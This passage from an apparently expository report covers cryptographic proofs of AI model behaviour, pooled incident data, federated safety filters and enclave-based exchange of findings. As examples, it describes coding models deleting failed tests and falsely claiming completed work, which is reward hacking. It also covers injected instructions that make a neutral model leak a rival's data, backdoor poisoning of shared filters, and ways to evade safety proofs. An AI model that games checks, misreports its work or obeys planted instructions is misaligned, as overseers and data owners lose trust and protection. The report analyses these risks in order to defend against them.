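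The proofs have some gaps when answers are longer. FlashProve limits the question and answer to a combined 1,024 tokens, which is too short for most tests of AI agents. By default, a proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after the given text. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg points out that a reply cut short passes as a complete, shorter reply, so a developer could end an answer just before it turned harmful. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the rule for when to stop, but they are at least 106 megabytes. *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) keeps proofs manageable by making a separate constant-size proof for each layer of the model.

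B has fewer parties to trust than with an enclave, but still relies on the fingerprint function and the program that checks the proofs. The FlashProve team proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge for a single request. According to Song, the Lean proofs do not yet establish zero knowledge for batches of requests, which the system uses to reach its best speed. The programs have only been through ordinary testing. A bug in the checking program could let a false claim through, and a bug in the proving program could leak A's weights.

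### Why the proof covers an integer version of the model

Language models normally run on floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of the steps. On a machine that keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. A GPU may change the order depending on how many requests it is handling, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers between runs. These differences usually don't affect the answer, but if two candidate tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks and therefore the text that follows.

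A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right result, so most systems approximate the model in whole numbers and prove the approximation's calculation instead. But proof systems calculate modulo a prime, which makes some different whole numbers equivalent. Modulo 101, for instance, 104 is the same as 3, and a cheat could pass off one as the other. Solberg prevents this by proving that every quantity stays too small to wrap around.

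The approximation behaves differently from the original. On a collection of Wikipedia text, Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the ordinary version at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's integer model differed from the ordinary one at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The accuracy of Sable's version fell by less, from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU and from 88.6% to 88.0% on a set of school mathematics problems.

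If A proves a safety score for the integer version of its model but sells the floating-point version, the score doesn't cover the model the customer uses. Attestable Audits has the same problem, because its enclave tested a compressed model. Two versions with similar average scores may still differ in which dangerous requests they refuse. A could avoid this by serving the integer version to customers too. Solberg's software for doing so generated tokens at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version when handling 32 requests at once.

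Song objects that an honest provider serving the floating-point version will sometimes give an answer that the integer version would not have given, and then it can't produce a proof. Whether a proof fails depends on the hidden numbers inside the model, so repeated failures leak information about them.

### Checking samples or repeating the calculation

Song's FlashProve-Next tries to prove the calculation that runs in production. The provider serves the model as usual, commits to a record of the calculation, and then proves only randomly chosen pieces of it. Each piece must match the committed weights within normal GPU rounding error. In tests on five models, none of about 1.85 million honestly calculated blocks fell outside this tolerance.

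If a fraction σ of the calculation is false and the proof covers k random pieces, the chance of catching the provider is

1 − (1 − σ)^k.

If half of the calculation is false, checking ten randomly chosen pieces will catch it 99.9% of the time. But a provider that derives the random choices itself can retry in private until the selection misses the false pieces. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, so keeping the provider's overall chance of cheating successfully below 2⁻⁴⁰ takes 105 samples from each of three groups, or 315 in all.

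Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the tokens, and pass every time. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and 6.6 times the proving work. Song designed the system to catch providers that save money by using a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output. That exclusion is serious for a safety test because changing a few words can turn a harmful answer into a refusal.

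Proving is also still slow. For a model with 600 million parameters, a variant with 153 samples took about 570 seconds to prove an answer that the model had produced in 5.5 seconds. Song suggests proving one response in a hundred and relying on deterrence for the others.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds but offers weaker guarantees. The server commits to every intermediate value. The client picks one output value, checks that it follows from the values feeding into it, picks one of those, and continues back to the input. Checking isolated values at random did not work, because two models given the same input tend to differ noticeably only in the later layers. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, checking a path this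 way caught every substitution of a very different model. The method does not guarantee that an answer is exactly right, and it is not zero-knowledge, because the client sees real values from inside the model.

Other methods repeat the calculation. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. A checker then runs the model on the finished text, which is much faster than generating it, and compares the resulting values with the fingerprint. The method tolerates differences between GPUs, but the checker needs the weights.

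Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version for two competing servers, at least one of which must be honest. If their answers differ, a referee repeatedly halves the calculation to find the first step on which they disagree, then checks only that step. For a million steps, the search takes about 20 rounds. This method suits open models, but with a secret model A would have to give its weights to a second organisation, which the proof was meant to avoid.

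### Valid proofs from trivial weights

A commitment fixes the weights but doesn't show that they are any good. In 2026, Gong, Liu and Li published an attack called Hollow-LLM that exploits this. As Song summarises it, a provider whose architecture is public but whose weights are secret can fill most of a nominally huge model with zeros or simple patterns. The proofs remain valid because the answers come from the committed weights, but producing them takes only a fraction of the expected computation.

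The four-question test shows that a valid proof can mean little. If A commits to the weights 0 and 0, every result is zero, so the model always answers no. It gets three out of four, the same score as the weights 3 and −2, and the proof is equally valid. Committing beforehand would not have prevented this, because A could choose zeros without seeing the questions.

An early commitment helps once other evidence refers to it. If customers demand proofs against the same commitment that A used in the test, A has to either sell the hollow model or admit to a substitution. Customers would soon notice a model whose output is always "no", but they would be less likely to notice a decent small model padded with zeros to look like a large one. An auditor who inspected the weights could vouch for the commitment, but A would then have to show the auditor its weights. For an open model, anyone can recalculate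 a plain fingerprint like Sable's from the published files.

The attack matters most for one of the uses that Anthropic proposes, checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Such rules might require a company to show that its chips are serving customers rather than training a new model. Proofs from a hollow model could greatly overstate how much work the chips were doing, so the company could use the spare capacity for training. Song proposes hiding the architecture as well and having users rely on the provider's official commitment and on published measurements of which shortcuts the checks detect.

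B's test could not distinguish a working model from an empty one, because the correct answer to three of its four questions was "no". A better proof system would not have fixed this, and it would not fix the flaws in a real benchmark either. If A proves that its model refused all 1,000 of B's requests for help with a weapon, B knows only that these weights refused those requests. B cannot conclude that the model would refuse a request worded differently, that it did not recognise the test, or that the requests covered the most dangerous things it can do.

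## Pooling incident records, attack indicators and training data for safety filters

Frontier developers already pool some safety data by showing it to one another. No public description of these exchanges mentions multiparty computation, private set intersection, secure enclaves or any other privacy-preserving method.

### What developers share today

The main channel for pooling this material is the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 agreement to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the Forum's staff spent the preceding year settling the agreement's scope with members' experts and lawyers. Permitted uses of the shared information include generating synthetic examples to train models against known weaknesses.

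The Frontier Model Forum reports that the exchange has helped members improve their safeguards. The Forum says it has also used the shared material to develop guidance and test datasets on prompts that could have harmless or dangerous uses. It plans to bring in other frontier developers. It says "legal and technical infrastructure" keeps the exchange confidential but names no technique, and Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works. The members may have stronger protection than they disclose.

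Distillation gave rival developers a reason to share more information. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer might reach. In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three US companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect such campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a later campaign, which began in July, in which the operators manipulated models into revealing their hidden reasoning.

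The American government has proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). Such centres let companies in one industry, such as banking, warn each other about attacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the White House's 2025 AI plan asked the Department of Homeland Security to create one for AI, which would be the first not tied to a single industry. In February 2026, an official at the cybersecurity agency CISA said that talks were continuing and that he knew of no completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026).

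Supporters disagree about what the centre should do. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) want it to pass threat intelligence both ways between frontier developers and national security agencies. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing centre, argued for using the centres that already exist in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. The Forum's executive director took a similar view before a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), arguing that building on trusted relationships is faster than starting new institutions.

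In July the government announced a narrower group, in which AI developers and providers of essential services share software vulnerabilities that AI systems have found (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). CISA published a voluntary process for sharing AI incidents (CISA, 2025), but it has been absent from public discussion of a newer White House task force on AI. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, experts told Geller (2026) that the task force could struggle without the agency.

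In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked information sharing as the second most important priority for AI security and secure enclaves as the fourth. The paper treats them as separate projects, and the enclave project is about protecting a company's own weights, code and data. Joint analysis would combine the two projects, and the three developers could start with their incident records.

### A joint rate of incidents

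A total of 80 ransomware attempts is hard to interpret without knowing how much the models were used. Suppose A, B and C also count their conversations for the quarter.

| | Confirmed attempts | Conversations (millions) | Attempts per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 2.0 |
| B | 25 | 5 | 5.0 |
| C | 15 | 5 | 3.0 |
| All three | 80 | 30 | 2.7 |

A has the most incidents but the lowest rate. Both columns of raw figures are sensitive, since the number of conversations shows how much business a company has. The developers could publish the joint rate without revealing either:

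1. They agree on categories and on a unit. If one account asks for ransomware thirty times, they have to decide whether that is one attempt or thirty. They also decide whether a blocked request counts, and whether a human reviewer must confirm each case.
2. Each developer's reviewers label the same 100 invented cases. If A's reviewers call 60 of them incidents and C's call only 30, C's count of 15 might have been 30 by A's standard, and the definition needs more work.
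3. Each developer closes its records for the quarter and publishes a commitment to them.
4. Their servers add up the incidents and the conversations separately, using secret sharing.
5. The servers divide one hidden total by the other and release only the rate, 2.7 per million.

Division is slow under multiparty computation, but one division per quarter adds almost no computing time. The developers also have to choose which average to use. The pooled rate, 2.7, describes the typical conversation and depends mostly on A. The simple average of the three rates, 3.3, gives each company equal weight.

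Publishing only the rate makes collusion a little harder. B and C know that together they had 40 attempts in 10 million conversations, but they also need A's traffic to calculate A's count. If they estimate from public user numbers that A had 20 million conversations, they can calculate 2.7 × 30 − 40 = 41, which is almost exactly A's count. Rates for many small categories would leak more, so the group would have to merge rare categories or add noise.

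The rate also depends on how thoroughly each developer searches. Reviewing a random sample usually corrects for this, but at 2.7 attempts per million conversations, a sample of 100,000 would contain 0.27 attempts on average, so most samples would contain none. The developers would do better to run the same filter over all their conversations and have people review what it flags, which requires a filter they all accept.

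### Matching accounts, prompts and files

For attack indicators, the developers want to know which entries on their lists a rival has also flagged. They first agree on formats, so that a telephone number with a country code matches the same number without one. They then choose which matches the protocol releases. For attackers who spread their work across companies, it is better to release entries on at least two lists, because requiring all three would miss an account that appears at A and C but not at B. Private set intersection can keep the remaining entries hidden. Staff at the companies that flagged the same entry compare their evidence before anyone blocks the customer.

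That last step matters because a match may be innocent. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, companies that distil American models buy access through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries. An intermediary's network address could appear on every developer's list and also serve thousands of ordinary customers. Some resellers strip out the user details, which leaves nothing to match. The agencies therefore also recommend watching how accounts behave, for example whether new ones immediately use their full allowance. Developers cannot compare behaviour by matching lists, but they could add up statistics about it.

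Prompts are harder to match than accounts. A fingerprint changes completely when one word changes, so exact matching finds only attackers who copy and paste. Consider two requests:

- write code that encrypts every file on a hospital server
- write code that encrypts every file on a clinic server

Their fingerprints have nothing in common. The developers could instead fingerprint every run of three consecutive words. Each request has eight such runs. Six of the ten different runs appear in both requests, so the overlap is 0.6. A rule that reports any overlap above 0.5 would catch the pair. It would miss "lock up the clinic's documents until they pay", which shares no run with either request.

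Embeddings can catch that version. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This method takes much more computation, because the protocol has to measure the distance between every pair. Two lists of 10,000 prompts each need 100 million comparisons. Developers could not safely avoid this work by exchanging the embeddings openly, because short texts can often be recovered from them word for word, as researchers at Cornell University showed in 2023.

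Short, regular entries have the opposite weakness, because they are open to the dictionary attack. A payment card has 16 digits, but the first eight often identify the issuer and the last is a check digit, which leaves only ten million possible cards per issuer to try. A cap on the length of lists would stop this, but B would still need only one entry to find out whether A has flagged a particular journalist. A failed match also reveals information, since an intruder at B could submit a new jailbreak and learn that A had not noticed it.

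The developers could require every entry to have a case file that was opened before the matching began. Matches should be rare enough for an auditor to check the file behind each one. The auditor would also have to sample the rest of the list to catch probes that failed to match.

### What made the sharing of image fingerprints work

Technology companies have matched fingerprints of child sexual abuse images for well over a decade. The best-known tool is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College developed in 2009. It shrinks a picture, removes the colour and records how brightness changes across a grid. Resizing or recompressing the picture barely changes the result, so the tool finds altered copies that an ordinary fingerprint would miss. In the United States, the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children distributes lists of fingerprints, which companies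 compare with what users upload.

Several conditions made this possible. The same images circulate for years, so an old fingerprint remains useful. The law defines the material and requires American companies to report what they find, though it does not require them to search. The clearing house may lawfully hold the images, so its staff can check entries. A company that uses the list reveals nothing about its own customers until it finds a match.

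Terrorist material meets fewer of these conditions because governments disagree about what counts as terrorist. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017, and the forum dealt with this disagreement by starting from the United Nations' list of terrorist groups. Each member still decides for itself whether to remove a matching post.

AI developers could copy the arrangement for malicious files and widely reused jailbreaks, but it doesn't fit most misuse. Attackers can use a model to reword a prompt in seconds, no law defines a suspicious conversation, and the accounts on any list of suspects would belong to customers.

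Apple tried to add cryptography to image matching in 2021. Its plan used private set intersection to compare photos on iPhones with the clearing house's fingerprints, and secret sharing so that Apple would learn nothing about a user with fewer than about 30 matches. Within weeks, researchers had produced different images with the same fingerprint. The cryptography would have protected users' photos, but users could not read or verify the list of fingerprints, and critics objected that a government could have other pictures added to it. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

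### Training a filter without pooling conversations

A safety filter is a smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. To train it well, developers need both harmful examples and harmless ones that look similar, such as a security teacher's questions about ransomware. The Forum's members can already exchange jailbreaks, but the harmless examples are harder to share because they are ordinary customers' conversations.

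Federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, leaves the conversations where they are and moves the model instead. In each round:

1. A coordinator sends every developer the filter's current weights, w.
2. Developer k trains the filter for a short time on its own nₖ examples and subtracts w from the result. The difference is its update, Δₖ.
3. The coordinator averages the updates, giving more say to developers with more examples, and adds the average to the old weights:

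w_new = w + Σ (nₖ/n) × Δₖ, where n is the total number of examples.

Suppose one of the filter's weights is 0.500. A has 4,000 examples and proposes raising the weight by 0.10. B has 2,400 and proposes lowering it by 0.02, and C has 1,600 and proposes raising it by 0.06. The average change, weighted by number of examples, is 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.056, so the new weight is 0.556. The developers repeat this for every weight, over many rounds.

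An update can reveal the examples it was computed from. A very simple filter might have one weight for each word in the dictionary. If A trains it on a single prompt, only the weights for the words in that prompt change, so the coordinator can identify those words from the update. Language models often have a similar table of word weights in their first layer. Averaging over thousands of prompts makes individual words harder to identify, but a rare word such as a customer's name may still be recognizable. In 2019, researchers at MIT reconstructed images and sentences from the updates of larger networks.

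Secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Google researchers published the standard protocol in 2017. Each pair of developers agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. In thousandths, the weighted updates above are 50, −6 and 12. Let the secret numbers be 310 for A and B, 127 for A and C, and 845 for B and C, and keep only the last three digits as before:

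| | Weighted update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | + 310 + 127 | 487 |
| B | −6 | − 310 + 845 | 529 |
| C | 12 | − 127 − 845 | 40 |
| Sum modulo 1,000 | 56 | 0 | 56 |

The coordinator gets 56 and cannot tell who contributed what. The developers need n to weight their updates, and they can calculate it beforehand with another secret sum. The procedure uses only addition, so it avoids the slowdown of running a language model under multiparty computation. At four bytes per weight, each developer would send about 4 gigabytes per round for a filter with a billion weights.

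If C loses its connection after the masks are set, the masks it shares with the others no longer cancel. The full protocol handles this by giving the other participants pieces of the secret behind each mask, so that they can remove the masks that didn't cancel. Google designed it for thousands of phones, some of which always drop out. Three developers should abandon the round instead, because either of the remaining two could subtract its own update from the sum and learn the other's.

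If B and C collude, they can also work out A's update in any round, as with the total of 80. The finished filter may have memorised some of its training examples, and every participant gets a copy. Adding noise can limit both leaks but makes the filter somewhat less accurate. An attacker with a copy could try rewordings on it in private until one passed. If all three developers relied on the same filter, that wording might get past it at all three.

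Hiding the updates also hides sabotage. B, or an intruder at B, could train on examples that label any request containing a certain phrase as harmless. A small number of examples might be enough. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those models learned from ordinary training text, so the number does not apply directly to a shared filter.

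The protocol can require a proof that no update exceeds an agreed size. This prevents B from overwhelming the others in one round, but B can still make small harmful updates in every round. Each developer can also test the new filter on private examples, though these are unlikely to include the trigger phrase. A simpler protection is for each developer to keep running its own filter and block whatever either filter rejects. A sabotaged shared filter then cannot let through anything the developer's own filter would have caught, but more harmless requests are blocked. If each filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, the two together could block up to 1%.

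### False, selective and inconsistent data

Secret inputs make lying easier in all three uses. Suppose A enters 10 incidents instead of 40, and the protocol correctly computes a total of 50. B and C believe that total, but A subtracts the false 10 and adds the true 40, so only A knows the real total is 80.

Company A could mislead the others without entering anything false. It might count only the attacks it blocked and leave out those that succeeded, or use a narrower definition than the others. If the companies exchanged case files, Company C might notice that A had sent no cases from its business customers, but in a secret sum C sees only the total and can't tell that those cases are missing.

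A has reasons to under-report besides the fear that a high count will look like weak safeguards. Finding more incidents costs money, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that taking part in an exchange could trigger duties to report to regulators. A also receives the total no matter what count it enters, so the protocol offers no reward for honest reporting.

Signed logs make it harder to change the figures afterwards. Whenever A's staff confirm an incident, their software adds an entry that includes a fingerprint of the previous one, and A regularly sends the latest fingerprint to the other developers. Deleting an old entry would change every later fingerprint. A can then prove, in an enclave or with a zero-knowledge proof, that the number it enters equals the number of entries for the quarter. This shows where the number came from, but not that the log is complete. *Crypto x AI, AI x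 Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit with a weather website: a computer can prove that it fetched the site's report, but not that it is raining.

An auditor needs access to the raw cases to find missing entries. Suppose A's detector flagged 400 accounts, of which 40 were real attempts, but A recorded only 10 of the attempts and marked the other 30 as harmless. An auditor who re-examines a random sample of 20 of the 390 accounts marked harmless has an 81% chance of finding at least one of the 30 attempts. With a sample of 50, the chance is about 99%. Small omissions are harder to catch. If A hid only four attempts, a sample of 50 would miss all of them more than half the time.

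A could defeat this audit by making its detector less sensitive, so that it flags fewer accounts. To test for that, outside testers could open ordinary accounts with each developer, send 20 requests for ransomware and see how many the developer records. If A catches 8 of the 20, its detection rate is about 40%, and its 40 real incidents suggest that there were about 100 attempts. With only 20 requests, the plausible range is about 60 to 210 attempts, so the testers would need to send several hundred requests to get a more precise estimate. The requests must also resemble real attacks, and A must not be able to recognise the testers.

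Legal protection would remove some reasons to hide incidents. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the government might have to publish what they submit. The law that shields American companies from some liability for sharing cyber threat data was close to expiring in November 2026, when the White House task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

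The planted requests could also weaken the incentive to hide counts if developers divide their counts by their measured detection rates before entering them, because a company that searches harder would no longer have a worse figure to report. A company that catches 18 of 20 planted requests and confirms 90 real attempts would enter 100, as would one that catches 4 of 20 and confirms 20 real attempts.

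## Letting an AI model read confidential research inside an enclave

Some safety findings cannot be shared through a sum or a list match because they are ideas written in prose. Suppose A has discovered that a common way of training models to write code also teaches them to hide their mistakes, and B has a method that seems to prevent this. Each would benefit from the other's finding, but whoever explains first has nothing left to offer in exchange.

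### The disclosure problem

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) described a "fundamental paradox": a buyer doesn't know what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay. Before seeing it, he can only guess, perhaps from what similar information was worth in the past. The economist Richard Nelson had raised the related problem in 1959 that an innovator who has spent heavily on an idea cannot attract funding without revealing it.

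A and B are each both a buyer and a seller. If A describes its discovery, B can reply that its own researchers already knew, and A can't prove otherwise. A non-disclosure agreement helps only a little. B would have to sign before knowing whether its staff are working on the same thing, and Arrow doubted that the law could define a piece of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones. Hints are risky too, because if B's researchers learned that a fix exists, they would know that the search is worthwhile.

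Arrow also pointed out that once information exists, society gains most if everyone gets it free. A developer that publishes its safety findings has no disclosure problem. A secure exchange is therefore useful for findings that would otherwise stay secret, but could do harm if it led developers to sell findings they would otherwise have published.

### The NDAI proposal

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, proposed a non-disclosure agreement that AI agents carry out inside a secure enclave. If A is selling to B, it works like this:

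1. A and B each appoint an AI agent to act for them in the enclave. If either refuses, there is no exchange.
2. A gives its agent the finding, and B gives its agent a budget.
3. A's agent shows B's agent everything, and the two bargain over a price.
4. Each agent accepts or exits. A's agent rejects any offer below A's share of the value.
5. If both accept, the enclave releases the finding to B and the payment to A. If either exits, or time runs out, the enclave deletes the session.

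A human expert could inspect the finding for B but could not forget it afterwards. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) uses game theory to study players who can commit to forgetting, and shows how a buyer who will forget whatever it declines to buy can escape Arrow's paradox. The seller must be able to verify the forgetting, and the enclave is meant to make that possible. Even then, A can learn something from a failed deal, since B may have declined because it already had the finding.

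A zero-knowledge proof could show, without revealing B's method, that it reduces hidden mistakes, but A would still have to think of every other relevant question to ask. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of a buyer who wants a forklift, gets proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, and receives an elephant, which an agent that sees the whole product would notice.

### The model and its main result

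In the paper's model, a finding is worth ω, which only the seller knows. Without the buyer's help, the seller can get only a fraction α₀ of that value. If the seller discloses the finding without protection, the buyer takes it without paying. The seller therefore discloses nothing and gets α₀ω, while the buyer gets nothing.

Inside the enclave, the agents split the gain from a deal equally. The price is

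P = θω, where θ = (1 + α₀)/2.

Suppose a finding is worth $8 million and the seller could get 20% of that, or $1.6 million, without the buyer. Then θ is 0.6 and the price is $4.8 million. The buyer gains $3.2 million, and the seller gains the same amount compared with keeping the secret. The main theorem is that with perfect agents and a sufficiently secure enclave, full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither side would gain by deviating.

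A system is "sufficiently secure" if an attack would cost more than the secret is worth. Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting the secret among enclaves run by five providers, any three of which could rebuild it. They estimate that this would protect a secret worth about $1 billion, though they call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc". The estimate addresses collusion between providers, but researchers have since broken individual enclaves with cheap equipment. Running the agents on split data would also be very slow.

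Real agents make mistakes, so the model adds a random error to the buyer's offer. The seller's agent refuses anything below the proper price, and the budget limits overpayment. With findings worth up to $10 million and a budget of $6 million, the effects look like this:

| Value of the finding | Proper price | Error in the offer | Result | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8m | $4.8m | none | deal at $4.8m | $3.2m |
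| $8m | $4.8m | −$0.5m | seller's agent refuses | 0 |
| $8m | $4.8m | +$0.5m | deal at $5.3m | $2.7m |
| $8m | $4.8m | +$3m | budget limits the price to $6m | $2m |
| $2m | $1.2m | +$5m | budget limits the price to $6m | −$4m |

If any value up to $10 million is equally likely, the buyer still gains on average with errors of up to $6 million in either direction. Without the budget limit, the buyer could tolerate errors of only up to $4 million. But half of all deals fail, because every error on the low side leads to a refusal. The paper also reports that a buyer can tolerate errors larger than the value of the most valuable finding, but its formulas show that this requires a seller who could get less than about a tenth of the value on their own.

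The result assumes that errors average out to zero and are no larger for complicated findings. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption may fail, and it seems likely to fail in safety research. B's agent would have to judge a written claim about a training run that it probably couldn't repeat inside the enclave, while A's agent would have a strong incentive to exaggerate. The model also fits an inventor who needs an investor better than it fits two rivals. A could keep using its finding after sharing it, but would lose any lead the finding gave it.

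*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes a simulated market in which agents inspect information, then forget what they don't buy. Inspection led to better results, but the models had biases that made them buy irrationally. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) adds that the inspecting agent may lack related information that its owner has. B's agent can't tell whether A's discovery is new to B unless B loads its own unpublished research into the enclave too.

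### A neutral model as the third party

The developers could instead give both findings to one model that acts for neither. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for computations too loosely defined for cryptography. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on the model's inputs and outputs. The model must be capable of the task and keep no memory between uses, and the system around it must control where information flows.

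In one example from Shumailov and colleagues, which is close to the case of A and B, several research groups load their lists of current projects and learn only whether they are competing with each other. In another, a public model reads proprietary code and checks it against a user's concerns. They call this a "soft guarantee", but it might have helped in the 2026 test of a Google model, when the evaluator could not inspect some of the code that handled its questions.

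They also acknowledge that the approach rests on heuristic assumptions rather than mathematical proof. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model now long out of date, to check whether the colouring of a network followed a simple rule, it was right only 35% of the time. It did better when it wrote a program to do the checking, so a neutral model should also leave exact comparisons to ordinary software.

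### Do two incidents share a cause?

Suppose developer A's coding model has been deleting tests it failed, and developer B's has been claiming to have done work it never did. Each developer has a file of transcripts, training records and staff notes. Both bought training exercises from the same contractor, but neither knows that the other is a customer. The contractor's automatic grader read only the model's final message and rewarded any claim of success.

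A and B agree on an open model, a prompt and two permitted answers, yes and no. Each checks the enclave's attestation and sends its file encrypted. The model reads both files and outputs yes, which gives A and B a reason to let their staff talk. The enclave then deletes everything.

The model will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the developers use it to compare 100 pairs of incidents, of which 10 share a cause. If the model recognises nine of the 10 and wrongly answers yes for 10% of the other 90, it will give 18 yeses, half of them false. The model's reasons stay in the enclave, so nobody can tell which yeses are false without opening the files. The developers should first test the model on invented pairs with known causes.

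*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) reports the nearest measurement, from small open models run in a real enclave with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. In one task, the models had to name the categories shared by several parties' private sets of Wikipedia summaries. With safeguards on, they scored between 0.64 and 0.69 on a scale where 1 means no missed or mistaken categories. Larger models would probably do better, but finding the cause of a training failure is harder than identifying shared categories.

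A one-word answer limits how much leaks, but B may be able to choose what leaks. B could plant a sentence in its file telling the model to answer yes if A's file mentions a particular training method. If the model obeys, B learns about the method while A believes it has learned about the cause. Repeated questions make the leak worse because each answer can halve the possibilities, so ten answers are enough to pick out one cause among 1,000.

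In a safer design, separate copies of the model read the two files. Each copy picks a cause from an agreed list, and an ordinary program compares the picks. An instruction in B's file can change only B's pick. However, this design can't identify a shared cause that isn't on the list. B could also submit a false file to test a guess about A, so the developers should commit to their files beforehand and compare each incident only once.

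### Leaks through free-text answers

A yes doesn't tell A and B what to fix, so they will be tempted to ask for an explanation. Duddu and He measured how often such answers reveal secrets. When asked questions designed to extract protected details, unprotected models repeated some of those details word for word in 49 to 100% of answers.

Two safeguards together reduced leaks to 5% or less. The first was training the models to resist such questions, and the second was having another model check each answer and rewrite any that revealed a secret, even in paraphrase. Training alone sometimes increased leaks. In one task, one model leaked in 89% of its answers to indirect questions, such as requests to describe or spell out a secret, up from 61% without the training.

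Even a 5% leak rate is high for a valuable secret, because if each answer independently has a 5% chance of leaking, 20 answers have a 64% chance of at least one leak. The true rate for paraphrases may also be higher. Duddu and He used Qwen3-8B both to censor the answers and to judge whether they still leaked, so the judge could miss the same paraphrases as the censor. The owner also has to specify in advance which details are secret. In the tests, software marked items such as names, but an answer can reveal a research idea without containing any particular word that identifies it.

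Response time can also leak information. A longer list of shared causes takes longer to write, and the machine's host can time it. Duddu and He prevent this by making the model generate a fixed number of tokens every time. Their checking model added 8.6 seconds to answers that normally took two or three seconds, and a rewrite added another 29 seconds. That delay hardly matters for a few incident files.

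### Whether agents recognise a secure environment

NDAI agreements work only if A's agent actually discloses the finding. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this with ten models, each acting as the agent of an inventor whom a buyer's agent asks for technical details. Some agents were told that they were in an enclave, and some could also request an attestation. Another model scored how much they disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. These are the averages:

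| What the agent learned | All ten models | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| It is in an enclave | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation passed | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| It is in an enclave, but the attestation failed | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

All ten models disclosed less when the attestation failed, but when it passed, seven disclosed more and three disclosed less. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can detect danger but cannot reliably verify safety. The rise from 0.30 to 0.45 is also worrying, because a rival could make the same claim about an ordinary computer. GPT-5.2 disclosed more than half of the details even when told that messages might leak.

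The experiment used no enclave, and the attestations were text the researchers had written. An agent may be right to distrust such text, since anyone who controls its inputs can write "verified". A and B could avoid the problem by checking the attestation themselves before loading any secrets, then instructing their agents to disclose everything, though the agents would still have to comply. In an earlier trial by the same researchers with the board game Diplomacy, AI players formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under NDAI rules.

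### Whose model acts as judge

If A supplied the neutral model, B would worry that A had trained it to favour A or to respond to a secret phrase. Attestation can prove which weights ran, but not what they were trained to do. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that full attestation in practice requires open models, which both sides can test in advance. However, B could also experiment on its copy until it found a planted instruction that worked. The developers could reduce that risk by first committing to their files and then choosing the model at random from several open ones.

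Closed models can also run on protected hardware. InfoQ (2025) reported that Google's Private AI Compute runs its Gemini models this way for users' personal data. Those users already trust Google to supply the model, but an AI developer would be relying on a competitor's model to evaluate its research.

### From theory to working systems

No AI developer has publicly reported using either arrangement to exchange findings with a rival. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists confidential analysis by AI models as a question for future research. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which Claude agents acting for about 70 people closed 186 real-money deals worth more than $4,000 in total, but the study did not test an exchange of secrets.

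| Work | Stage | Enclave | Information |
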